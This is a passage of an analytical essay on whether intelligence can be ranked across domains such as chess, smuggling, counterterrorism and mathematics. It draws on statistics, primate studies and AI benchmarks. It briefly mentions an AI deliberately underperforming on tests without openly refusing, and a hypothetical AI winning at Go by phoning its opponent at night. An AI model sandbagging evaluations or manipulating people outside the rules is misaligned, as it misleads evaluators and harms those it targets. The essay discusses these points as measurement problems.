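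The distinction doesn't quite match the division between formal and practical domains. Chess players have books of openings, which are *techne*, but they also have a feel for positions that they can't fully explain, and mathematicians have a similar feel for which approach to a proof is promising. The domains differ in how people acquire this feel and how widely it applies. A chess player can lose ten thousand practice games without harm, and the lessons apply wherever chess is played. Militants need practice to avoid mistakes, but practising can draw the attention of the police, and what they learn in a guerrilla war may be of little use in a city.

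This makes it doubtful that counterterrorism is one domain, as chess is. Tests set in London and Kabul might rank the same officers differently, and a tester would have to sample many places to cover the domain. Kenney's evidence can't show how much the rankings would differ, because it comes from interviews, court documents and a few well-known plots, and nobody gave the same people tasks in both settings.

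### Fifty games or 112 years

In FIDE's tables, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 0.64 points per game, with a win worth 1 point and a draw half a point. Over n games, the stronger player should therefore finish 0.14n points above an even score. Chance also affects the total. If there are no draws, the standard deviation of a single result is √(0.64 × 0.36), or 0.48, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.48√n. The expected lead reaches two standard deviations when

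0.14n = 2 × 0.48√n

which gives n = 47, or roughly 50 games. By then, the stronger player will be ahead about 98% of the time. Draws reduce the effect of chance, and if half the games were drawn, 22 would be enough. Two people playing one game a day could finish 50 games in under two months, and two computer programs could finish them in minutes.

Suppose that one counterterrorism agency's country suffers one attack a year on average, and another's suffers 0.75. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the variance of each country's total equals its expected total. After n years, the expected difference between the two is 0.25n and its standard deviation is √(n + 0.75n), or √(1.75n). For the difference to reach two standard deviations,

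0.25n = 2√(1.75n)

which gives n = 112 years. No agency stays the same for that long, and neither do its enemies. After ten years, there would still be nearly a one-in-three chance that the better agency had suffered at least as many attacks as the worse one.

A 25% reduction in attacks would be a large achievement, but it would be hard to detect because attacks are so rare. If both countries had ten times as many attacks, 11 years would be enough.

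Counting plots that an agency stopped, as well as attacks that happened, gives more events. *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, from the British security research institute RUSI, gives such figures for July 2021 to November 2022. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said that it had disrupted eight "late-stage attack plots", and three attacks took place. If these eleven cases are comparable, 27% of advanced plots succeeded, but with so few cases the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61%. Waiting for more cases would narrow that range only slowly, since techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update* counts 19 late-stage attacks disrupted since the start of 2020, in figures from 2025.

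Counting disrupted plots also makes the score harder to interpret. An agency that disrupts eight plots could be good, or its country could have many plotters, and somebody has to judge which plots were serious. Some plots would have failed anyway, so a country with incompetent plotters can go a decade with few successful attacks even if its agency is mediocre. In an interview for the National Institute of Justice, *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), Kenney said that even the deadly train bombings in Madrid and London involved basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness".

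Mathematics is closer to chess in this respect if the tester sets the problems. If one person can solve 64% of problems of a certain kind and another 36%, a test of about 24 problems will separate them by two standard deviations. Research is much harder to score because a mathematician may prove only a few important theorems in a career, and different people usually work on different ones.

### Successes that leave no record

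More data doesn't help if the missing cases differ from the recorded ones, as they almost certainly do in smuggling. Suppose 100 skilled and 100 unskilled smugglers make one trip each, and inspectors catch 2% of the skilled smugglers and 20% of the unskilled. The prisons then receive 2 skilled smugglers and 20 unskilled. Half of the smugglers are skilled, but about 9% of the prisoners are, so anyone who studied only prisoners would greatly underestimate how capable smugglers are.

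*Drugs and Drones*, from the American research institute Brookings, describes a similar effect over time. Enforcement against drug trafficking has tended to remove the least competent traffickers and leave the toughest and most adaptable groups in business. An agency that gets better at catching people may therefore face stronger opponents the following year and see no improvement in its results. The selection problem also applies to Kenney's book. At least one of the traffickers he interviewed was in federal prison at the time, and the most successful ones may never have come to a researcher's attention.

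Customs officers also can't judge their success by the amount of drugs they seize. If they seize five tonnes, they may have stopped half of ten tonnes or a twentieth of a hundred, and they have no direct way to find out which. Chess doesn't have this problem because both players know about every game they play and who won it.

Most counterterrorism successes are secret, while failures are public. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reports that in October 2026 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said an investigation of a 13-year-old in Britain had produced information that allowed a foreign partner to prevent a lethal attack. This may well be true, but the public knows of it only because he mentioned it. A comparison of MI5 and the partner agency would also have to divide the credit between them, and it is unclear how to do that.

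Outsiders could learn more by running trials. A customs service can send its own people through a checkpoint with harmless packages and count how many the inspectors find. Because it knows how many it sent, it can calculate the inspectors' success rate, but only against the kind of smuggler that the testers know how to imitate.

### Contests that give no single ranking

So far the difficulty has been finding out which of two contestants is better, but sometimes there may be no fact to find, even with unlimited data. For example, three players might compete in a game with three phases, where whoever wins more phases wins the game. The table gives each player's strength in each phase.

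| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 2 |

P beats Q because it is stronger in phases 1 and 2, Q beats R because it is stronger in phases 1 and 3, and R beats P because it is stronger in phases 2 and 3. No ranking can agree with all three results, because rankings are *transitive*: one that put P above Q and Q above R would also have to put P above R, but P loses to R.

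Suppose each favourite wins only 70% of the time, and two players of the same type are evenly matched. The ranking then depends on the mix of opponents, so choosing the opponents has the same effect as choosing the weights of domains. If 60% of the opponents are Qs, 20% are Ps and 20% are Rs, P scores 58%, Q 50% and R 42%. If 60% are Rs instead and the others are evenly split, Q comes first with 58% and P comes last with 42%.

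Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, looked for such cycles in nine games, including versions of Go and the computer game StarCraft II. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at many strengths, including some set up to lose. They calculated how each player did against every other, then found a mix of players that no single opponent could beat on average. These players formed the top group. They then removed this group and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means many styles of play coexist at about the same level, with each beating some of the others. P, Q and R would form one group of three.

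In all the real games, the groups were small among the best and worst players and largest in between, giving a shape like a spinning top. Rankings are therefore more reliable for champions than for average players, where P, Q and R could all have the same Elo rating even though every match between them had a clear favourite.

Studies of human play have found a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts the rock-paper-scissors cycles that pass through each strategy in data from real chess, and the shape stays the same when the measure of strength changes. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on an AI system for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), uses more than 10,000 games from an online platform and finds that cycles are most common among strategies that win between 40% and 60% of the time.

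Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Such a cycle could consist of programs that begin by spelling out their own serial numbers with their stones. Each pair then looks up its two numbers in a shared table that specifies the winner, and the other program loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Half a Go board has room for serial numbers of about 1,000 bits. The proof shows that the full set of strategies has no transitive ranking, but it is little evidence about serious players because these programs would be terrible at Go.

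The spinning-top shape may not extend to the practical domains. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that it belongs to games people enjoy, since players want to feel that practice makes them better. A game in which skill never affected who won would probably not have lasted as long as chess. They found a different shape in Blotto, a game that theorists study. Two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the side that sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The groups keep growing as play improves, because a better player has to mix more arrangements of troops to stay unpredictable.

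Guarding a border looks more like Blotto than like chess, because customs services have to spread inspectors across many crossings and smugglers look for the thinly guarded ones. If the resemblance holds, even the best smugglers and customs services might have no fixed ranking, though nobody seems to have collected the results needed to check this.

Chess players alternate colors, which cancels out the advantage of moving first, but a smuggling network and a customs service can't swap roles. How often each side wins therefore depends on the advantages of its role as well as its ability. A tester can compare smugglers with other smugglers, but only if they face equally good inspectors.

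### Shortcuts outside the rules

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky wants a definition of intelligence that gives credit for shortcuts such as snatching the opponent's queen. He also wants intelligence to be measurable by a practical test. He admits that these two aims conflict, and he gives up the test in his own definition.

He has a similar example about Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could plan only with legal moves. A more general AI trying to win might learn that people play worse when they are tired, and phone Lee in the middle of the night. To come up with this plan, it would need to understand phones, sleep and people, and that knowledge doesn't help in choosing moves.

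If a computer wins a game of Go by phoning its human opponent, the referee can disqualify it to keep the game a test of skill at Go. Letting the result stand would test something closer to general intelligence, but less reliably, because the trick depends on whether the opponent leaves a phone on and would fail against another computer. Chess is easy to score because its laws exclude nearly everything that people might do to win. Mathematics has a similar problem, since a copied proof passes the same check as an original one.

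Smuggling has no referee to rule out any method. Kenney describes corruption as a normal part of the Colombian trade, although paying an official to look away is much like bribing the arbiter in chess. The goal is also unsettled, because he found that traffickers often gave up profit for safety. A tester who scored them on profit alone would underrate a cautious smuggler who had achieved what he set out to do.

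Counterterrorism agencies have rules to follow, but a count of attacks doesn't show whether they followed them. Romero Cevallos criticises Kenney for playing down states' human rights violations in fighting terrorism. If torture or mass detention did reduce attacks, an agency that used them would score better on a measure based on attacks. He also objects that Kenney doesn't question the very broad definitions of "terrorist" that some governments use. An agency with a broader definition can report catching more terrorists without protecting people any better.

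A tester could avoid these problems, along with the legal ones, by simulating a border and letting subjects play both sides. Everyone would face the same conditions, and the computer would record every success. But subjects could do only what the designers had thought to program, so the test would be more like a board game than real smuggling. Good results would be evidence of real ability only to the extent that the designers had included what matters at a real border.

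### Being unable and being unwilling

A low score in chess usually means that the player is weak, because most people who play are trying to win. A low score in drug smuggling may instead reflect unwillingness. Most people have never tried to smuggle drugs and never would, and AI developers commonly train their systems to refuse to help with it. A system that refuses every smuggling task scores zero, as does a system that doesn't know how to do them.

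In the four-domain example, mind C scored higher than A and B in every domain. If C refuses all smuggling tasks and the tester records a zero, its average falls from 87 to 67. That is still the highest average, but C no longer beats either of the others in every domain. If C also refuses the counterterrorism tasks, perhaps because they involve weapons, its knowledge is unchanged but its average falls to 47, below A's 57.5 and B's 60.

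Leaving refusals out of the average is fairer but can inflate the score. A system that refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 56 of the rest has solved 56% of all the tasks and 80% of those it attempted. If it refused mainly the most dangerous tasks, and these were also the hardest, 80% overstates its ability. It is safest to publish the refusal rate separately, so that readers can see how much of a low score comes from refusals.

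When a system refuses a task, testers can estimate its ability using lawful tasks that require similar skills, such as planning a delivery route when roads may close without warning, or finding weak points in a warehouse's security for its owner. Developers can also test a version of the system from before it learned to refuse. Neither method is conclusive, because the lawful task may leave out what makes smuggling difficult, such as persuading frightened people to trust you, and a system might deliberately do badly without openly refusing.

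Whether a refusal should count against a system depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to predict what the system will do when a customer asks for help with smuggling, a refusal should score zero, because that accurately predicts the help the customer will get. Predicting what would happen if a thief stole the system and removed its training to refuse requires an estimate of how well it could help if it didn't refuse.

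## Why different kinds of mind do well in different domains

One mind may be far better than another at chess and far worse at smuggling, even when both are trying their hardest. The difference comes partly from how each mind is built and partly from what it has to work with, such as computing time, practice, a body, or relatives who will vouch for it.

### Output as a function of inputs

In the 2008 exchange about defining intelligence, Robin Hanson proposed describing a mind with a *production function*, an economist's formula for how output depends on inputs. A shoe factory's function gives the number of shoes it can make with each combination of labour, leather and machinery, and a mind's function gives its performance on one kind of task for each combination of inputs such as computing time, memory and practice.

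Two hypothetical programs each have r units of computation to use. The Searcher examines as many possibilities as it can, and the Reader relies on patterns it has learned from a large library. In chess, the Searcher scores 10 × log₂r and the Reader scores 40 + 2 × log₂r. In smuggling, the Searcher scores 10 + log₂r and the Reader scores 40 + 3 × log₂r.

| Budget | Searcher, chess | Reader, chess | Searcher, smuggling | Reader, smuggling |
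|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 48 | 14 | 52 |
| 32 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 55 |
| 256 | 80 | 56 | 18 | 64 |

Each doubling of the budget adds ten points to the Searcher's chess score but only two to the Reader's. The Reader dominates with a budget of 16 units, but with 256 units the Searcher is far ahead in chess and neither program dominates the other. A tester can therefore change the ranking by changing the budget, even if the domains and their weights stay the same.

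Yudkowsky had suggested a simpler measure, the optimization a mind achieves divided by the resources it uses. Hanson thought this made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely agrees. He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thinks the second is probably the better design. The arithmetic supports this, because a mind that guesses blindly gains only about one bit by doubling its guesses, so gaining 40 bits from twice the computing is a huge improvement.

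He still wanted resources to count somehow, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as a human engineer. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years, and he expected human engineers with as much time and as many experiments to produce far better designs than biology has. This comparison only ranks minds with the same resources, though, and doesn't give either a number.

Yudkowsky also objected to production functions, which Hanson wanted to use to calculate how much output rises when an input rises slightly. He pointed out that this too requires dividing extra output by extra resources. His more serious objection is that the inputs and outputs of thinking are hard to count. A second copy of a file is worth almost nothing, so information doesn't add up the way shoes do. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, it is unclear how much of any resource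 they have used.

He also wanted to recognise intelligence from outside, without assuming what a mind is trying to do or how it ought to divide its resources. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, memory might be worth twice as much, or the mind might be wasting its processors. A clever agent may also achieve its goal by skipping the steps an economist was measuring.

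Most of these objections matter less if a tester has chosen the tasks and decided how to score them. Chess has a known goal and a countable output, so a tester can plot a player's results against thinking time. The objections are harder to answer for smuggling, where a bribe can replace the whole route that the tester planned to measure. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a more practical problem. We usually see each mind only with its own resources, and it may not be able to use others. A person with ten times as much memory might think better or be overwhelmed.

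The ranking also depends on which resource the tester counts. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from early 2025, reports that OpenAI's o3 model solved 92% of a set of visual puzzles, at about $2,900 per puzzle. The essay's author could usually get the key idea in five to ten seconds. Prices have fallen a great deal since then, but at the time a test that recorded only correct answers would have missed how much more o3 cost than a person.

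### Built-in assumptions and fast search

A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The same essay explains that the task isn't inherently hard. Multiplying one pair takes a few million very simple operations, which the phone does with about as much energy as there is in 0.00003 grams of fat. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes, because human brains have to handle each digit with machinery that evolved for other things.

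The reverse happens with seeing and moving. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined eyes and limbs for hundreds of millions of years, so infants start with assumptions about space, objects and bodies that suit the world, but with none that suit long multiplication.

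Built-in assumptions can be very narrow. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* points to people with prosopagnosia, who can tell objects apart but not faces, and to a much rarer condition in which people recognise faces but not objects. It also describes how infants specialise, distinguishing monkey faces about as well as human ones at six months but doing better with human faces by nine months. But the essay also gives evidence of flexibility in people born blind, whose visual brain areas take on other work, such as reading Braille.

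Chess falls between multiplication and vision. Deep Blue needed 480 custom chess chips to beat Kasparov, and it won only two of the six games, drawing three and losing one. Stockfish, a free program, now easily beats the best human players on a laptop. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that people aren't hopeless at chess, because a phone can do a lifetime of human multiplication in one second but no engine can do the same with a lifetime of human chess. Much of chess is judging patterns, which brains do fairly well, but it also helps to examine thousands of lines of play, which brains do badly. Engines improved further when their developers added neural networks to judge the positions the engines searched.

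### Children and apes on the same tests

Comparisons between species can show whether one mind is better in every domain or only in some. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture or copying a solution.

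If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar amount in both groups of tasks. They didn't.

| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

The children's lead over the chimpanzees is about 20 percentage points if the two groups of tasks count equally, about 15 if each of the 16 tasks counts equally, and zero if only the physical tasks count. A tester could even put the chimpanzees ahead, because they did better than the children at following a reward when its container changed places, adding quantities, and using a stick to reach food. The percentages need some care to interpret, because guessing would get half or a third of the answers right on some tasks and none on others.

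Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have specialised skills for learning from other people, which develop early and then help them acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. They would later use those skills to learn reading, engineering and chess. If so, an advantage in one domain at age two becomes an advantage in nearly every domain by adulthood.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) rejects this conclusion and those of eight similar studies. Besides species, the apes and children differed in where they were tested, how they were recruited, what they had practised before and how old they were. Herrmann's apes were between 3 and 21 years old. In an earlier experiment, children did better than a group of eight apes at finding hidden objects from a pointing gesture, but Leavens found that the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings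 did about as well as the children.

This criticism seems right about the social tasks, though it can't explain the whole pattern. If cages or strange surroundings had held the apes back, they should have done worse on the physical tasks too, but the chimpanzees tied with the children on those. A lack of relevant practice fits better, because it would mainly affect the social tasks. The children had spent two years with people who pointed at things for them. The experimenter was also always a human, so the apes had to read the gestures of another species. The study shows that the two groups had very different profiles, but it is much weaker evidence that the difference is innate.

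Children's social skills may also come partly from their physical helplessness as babies. Moore (2025) discusses this hypothesis in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*. A young chimpanzee can explore by itself, but a human baby, though just as curious, can't move far. It therefore spends its first year watching the people who look after it, and may go on learning mainly from people after that.

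Other animals also show that a species can be strong in one ability without being strong in others. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that apes, despite their larger brains, did not generally outperform monkeys in either physical or social ability. The two groups differed in narrower skills, such as tracking a moving object. Some of the monkeys had done similar experiments before, which may have helped them. New Caledonian crows are sophisticated tool users, but in *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, they showed no sign of understanding that a partner could be useful in the way a tool is.

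### Working memory and practice

Working memory is the small amount of information that a mind can hold and use at one moment. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who saw five numerals on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. He had to touch the squares in numerical order, and he was right about 79% of the time. None of nine humans came close. For a few years, many people believed that chimpanzees had better working memory than humans.

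The chimpanzee Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the humans hadn't practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) recounts that another pair of researchers then trained two university students until they did better than Ayumu. Two people per study is a very small sample, but it is enough to refute a claim that humans can't match Ayumu. Matsuzawa has since reported 80% accuracy with eight numerals, so the five-numeral results may not settle who would win the harder version.

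The original experiment compared one species' performance after a lot of practice with another's after none, so it couldn't show which species would do better with equal practice or which would improve faster.

Researchers disagree about how much chimpanzees can hold in mind. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the experiments and estimates their capacity at two items, give or take one, which would put them level with children of four or five. The traditional figure for human adults is seven, give or take two. But *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, describes a task in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best ones remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Some psychologists put the human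 figure at only four when people can't use tricks such as grouping items. The size of the human advantage therefore depends a good deal on the task and the human estimate used.

A larger working memory would help most in domains where someone has to combine many things at once. A proof that involves keeping track of seven conditions is much harder for a mind that can hold only two at a time than for one that can hold all seven. Extra working memory would help less with tasks like spotting a familiar face in a crowd, which don't require holding many separate items in mind.

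### Chess engines against language models

Language models are good at mathematics but bad at chess, even though the two have a lot in common as tests. *LLM Chess* (2025) ranked more than 50 models by how well they played against an opponent that moved at random, and only the best went on to face a chess engine. As of December 2025, no frontier model chose the best move even 40% of the time on chess puzzles that Epoch AI (2025) generated.

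*Deep Research Report* (2026) lists chess ratings of 3,653 for Stockfish, 2,840 for the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, and 758 for OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting. The exact gaps don't mean much, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines and people earn theirs against people, but the order is clear.

Language models may play chess badly partly because they have trouble keeping track of the board. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a blog post on a benchmark called ChessBench, reports that language models were barely at novice level in July 2026 and sometimes made illegal moves. A chess engine doesn't have this problem because its programmers gave it an exact record of where every piece is, while a language model has to work out the position from a list of moves or symbols.

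A third system, Queen, shows what a chess network and a language model each contribute. Released by a Princeton team in October 2026, it combines a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with a small language model. The network evaluates the position, and the language model reads the network's internal signals and writes a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the ratings.

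| System | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Engine network alone | 2,987 |
| Queen (network and language model) | 2,697 |
| Language model with the network removed | 514 |

Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. This may understate what it could have learned by itself, because the team had trained it to rely on the network's signals. Adding the language model also made the chess worse. The network alone is rated 290 points above Queen, so it should score about 84% against it. But the network can't explain a move, so Queen would score higher than the network on any set of domains that gave explanations enough weight.

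More training on chess can make up for some of the difference in design. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model that came close to much larger reasoning models. *Deep Research Report* also lists a Google DeepMind network that plays at 2,895 without searching ahead. DeepMind trained it on millions of games with Stockfish's evaluations attached, so in a sense Stockfish had done the searching in advance. This makes it hard to say that a domain rewards search rather than data, since enough of one can partly replace the other.

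Scores also depend on whether the tester lets a system use tools. A language model that can run programs could start Stockfish and copy its moves, which would raise its chess score by thousands of points. Before comparing scores, the tester has to decide whether a tool like Stockfish counts as part of the mind being tested.

### How long a task AI can do in each domain

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares abilities across domains on a single scale, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a system succeeds half the time. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor, about 1.8 for its software tasks. A system with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on about 35% of tasks that take people 200 minutes, and 23% of those that take 400.

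METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this to nine existing benchmarks.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, maths contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

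These levels are long out of date. For software, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. The comparison between domains is still informative. In 2025, the same generation of systems could do an hour or more of a programmer's work but only a minute or two of clicking through menus. Tool design explains some of this gap, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that one benchmark's developers examined. It doesn't obviously explain the similar results on another benchmark, where the system could read the web page as text.

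Driving improved most slowly, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. But one company's cars are weak evidence about physical skills in general, and a road test also requires reliability far above 50%.

Human time isn't a perfect common unit either. A video's length barely predicted how hard questions about it were for AI, so METR left videos out of the main comparison. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A single horizon can also hide very uneven performance. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results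 on the rest.

### Automatic checking, and trust

METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same domain, partly because a computer can score them easily. Developers can then let a model attempt such tasks millions of times and reinforce whatever works. METR also found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

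Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely efficient programs can approximate the best answer to a problem, along with a version for Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new. In November, AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths between the corners of many-dimensional shapes, and Lean verified the proof, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* The same month, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

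Automatic checking explains at most part of why language models do well in mathematics. Chess is even easier to score, and language models were still poor at it while they were successfully solving contest problems in mathematics. Checking makes it possible to train a model by trial and error, but AI developers have to decide to do it, and they have had more reason to invest in mathematics than in chess. A proof checker also can't be used to find which idea to try next.

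Ordinary office work is harder to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own capability index. The laboratories have stronger models than these public ones, so this isn't a direct comparison with the systems behind the proofs. It is also one employer's opinion of its own tasks. Still, it suggests that AI's performance in the domains where it has advanced most is a poor guide to its performance in the rest.

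Smuggling has almost none of the features that helped in mathematics. There is no checker, a failed attempt may end in prison, and nobody publishes millions of worked examples. Smuggling also depends on trust. Kenney's trafficker Freddy needed a family friend to vouch for him, and an AI system has no such connections. It also can't go to prison, so partners might find it hard to believe that it has as much to lose as they do. A person working with it could supply the contacts and do the physical work, and together they might do well at something neither could manage alone. METR's tasks measure little of this, because METR designed them to need no other people.

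### Do abilities travel together?

If each domain rewards a different mixture of inputs, a mind built for one domain might beat a generalist in it and take much less effort to build. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong models power as the product of three scores to show how specialists could outperform generalists overall. He supposes that the following three minds take equal effort to build.

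| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

The most lopsided mind is the most powerful, even though multiplying scores penalises low scores. Armstrong adds that it might be hard to combine specialists. If combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) produced only (21, 21, 5), the result would have a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 that each has alone. If they combined without loss, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

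The result depends on what scores the same amount of effort can produce. If the effort that produces (100, 5, 5) could also produce (14, 14, 14), the generalist would have a power of 2,744 and win. Armstrong doesn't claim to know how much effort each set of scores really takes. He offers the numbers as an example of how general intelligence could turn out to be a poor use of effort, and he still thinks general intelligence is possible and the most worrying kind of AI.

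He added the model after an objection from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI. Wei Dai argued that if specialised minds were the better use of resources, evolution should already have filled the world's niches with them. Instead, one fairly general species learned to do hundreds or thousands of specialised jobs, including chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced a specialist in any of them.

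Armstrong replied that most animal minds are extremely specialised. He accepted that humans are very successful, but thought this might only show that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot, helped by a culture that accumulates knowledge. That wouldn't mean that greater general ability would achieve more. Someone in the thread answered that the range from ordinary people up to the mathematician John von Neumann shows no sign of diminishing returns, and that it would be odd if they began just above him.

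Wei Dai's argument seems to be a strong reason to think that generality is useful when the available jobs keep changing, but it is weaker evidence against specialists in any one domain. Programming has existed for less than a century, so evolution has had no time to produce an animal specialized for it. Niches that have existed for long enough often have specialists, such as bats with sonar. Engineers work much faster than evolution, and in chess they built a specialist that no human can beat.

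Yudkowsky thinks people tend to underestimate how much unlike tasks have in common. Sailing a ship, forging iron and fighting with a spear all involve breaking a long plan into familiar chunks and correcting movements as they happen, but an ancient Greek, who didn't know how the brain works, would have seen them as separate skills. If human brains do these things better than chimpanzee brains, that would explain why humans are better at all three tasks. He is comparing species rather than individual people, so his argument doesn't rest on g.

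Yudkowsky also argues that because brain research has already revealed work shared between tasks that nobody had noticed, further research will probably reveal more, so we should raise our estimates of how much is shared now. This isn't persuasive, because brain research has also revealed separate machinery for faces. Yudkowsky himself notes that some people expected superhuman Go to require general AI, and it didn't.

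*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* frames the disagreement as two hypotheses. The first is that a single efficient method works for most real problems, so getting better at prediction in one domain makes a mind better at it in others. The second is that a general mind is a collection of narrow methods plus something that chooses among them, and it has to learn each new domain more or less separately. The essay suggests that the human brain is more like a collection, though the reuse of visual areas in blind people is some evidence against this.

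In METR's results, software, science and mathematics all improved quickly at the same time, but this is weak evidence for the first hypothesis. Developers were adding computing power and training data for all three over those years, which could raise every score without any one skill helping another. Better evidence would come from training a model in only one domain and measuring how its scores change in the others.

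How much skill in one domain carries over to another probably depends on the pair. Yudkowsky compares an AI that could do good things but not bad ones to a self-driving car that could drive only if it were blue. Driving a red car takes the same skills, so the designer would have to deliberately prevent the AI from driving one. Tic-tac-toe and biology are at the other extreme, since a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly and do nothing else. Smuggling and customs work seem much closer to the two cars, because an inspector who is good at guessing where drugs are hidden already knows a lot about where to hide them.

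## How current measures of AI choose their domains

Skill in one domain carries over only partly to others, so any measure of AI needs a rule for choosing tasks. Testers have tested the abilities that psychologists measure in people, sampled work that employers pay for, collected questions that experts find hard, and invented tasks that nobody has practised. An AI system can look nearly perfect under one of these rules and mediocre under another.

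### Abilities borrowed from human tests

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. It takes its domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll taxonomy of human abilities, with small changes, and gives each of ten abilities 10% of the total score. The table shows the scores of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, in each ability, and what its totals would be under two other weightings.

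| Ability | GPT-5's share of the marks | Equal weights | Exam weighting | Memory weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90% | 10% | 20% | 5.7% |
| Reading and writing | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5.7% |
| Mathematics | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5.7% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70% | 10% | 20% | 5.7% |
| Working memory | 40% | 10% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 10% | 3.3% | 20% |
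| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 10% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Visual processing | 40% | 10% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Auditory processing | 60% | 10% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Speed | 30% | 10% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| **GPT-5's total** | | 57% | 79% | 44% |
| **GPT-4's total** | | 27% | 39% | 24% |

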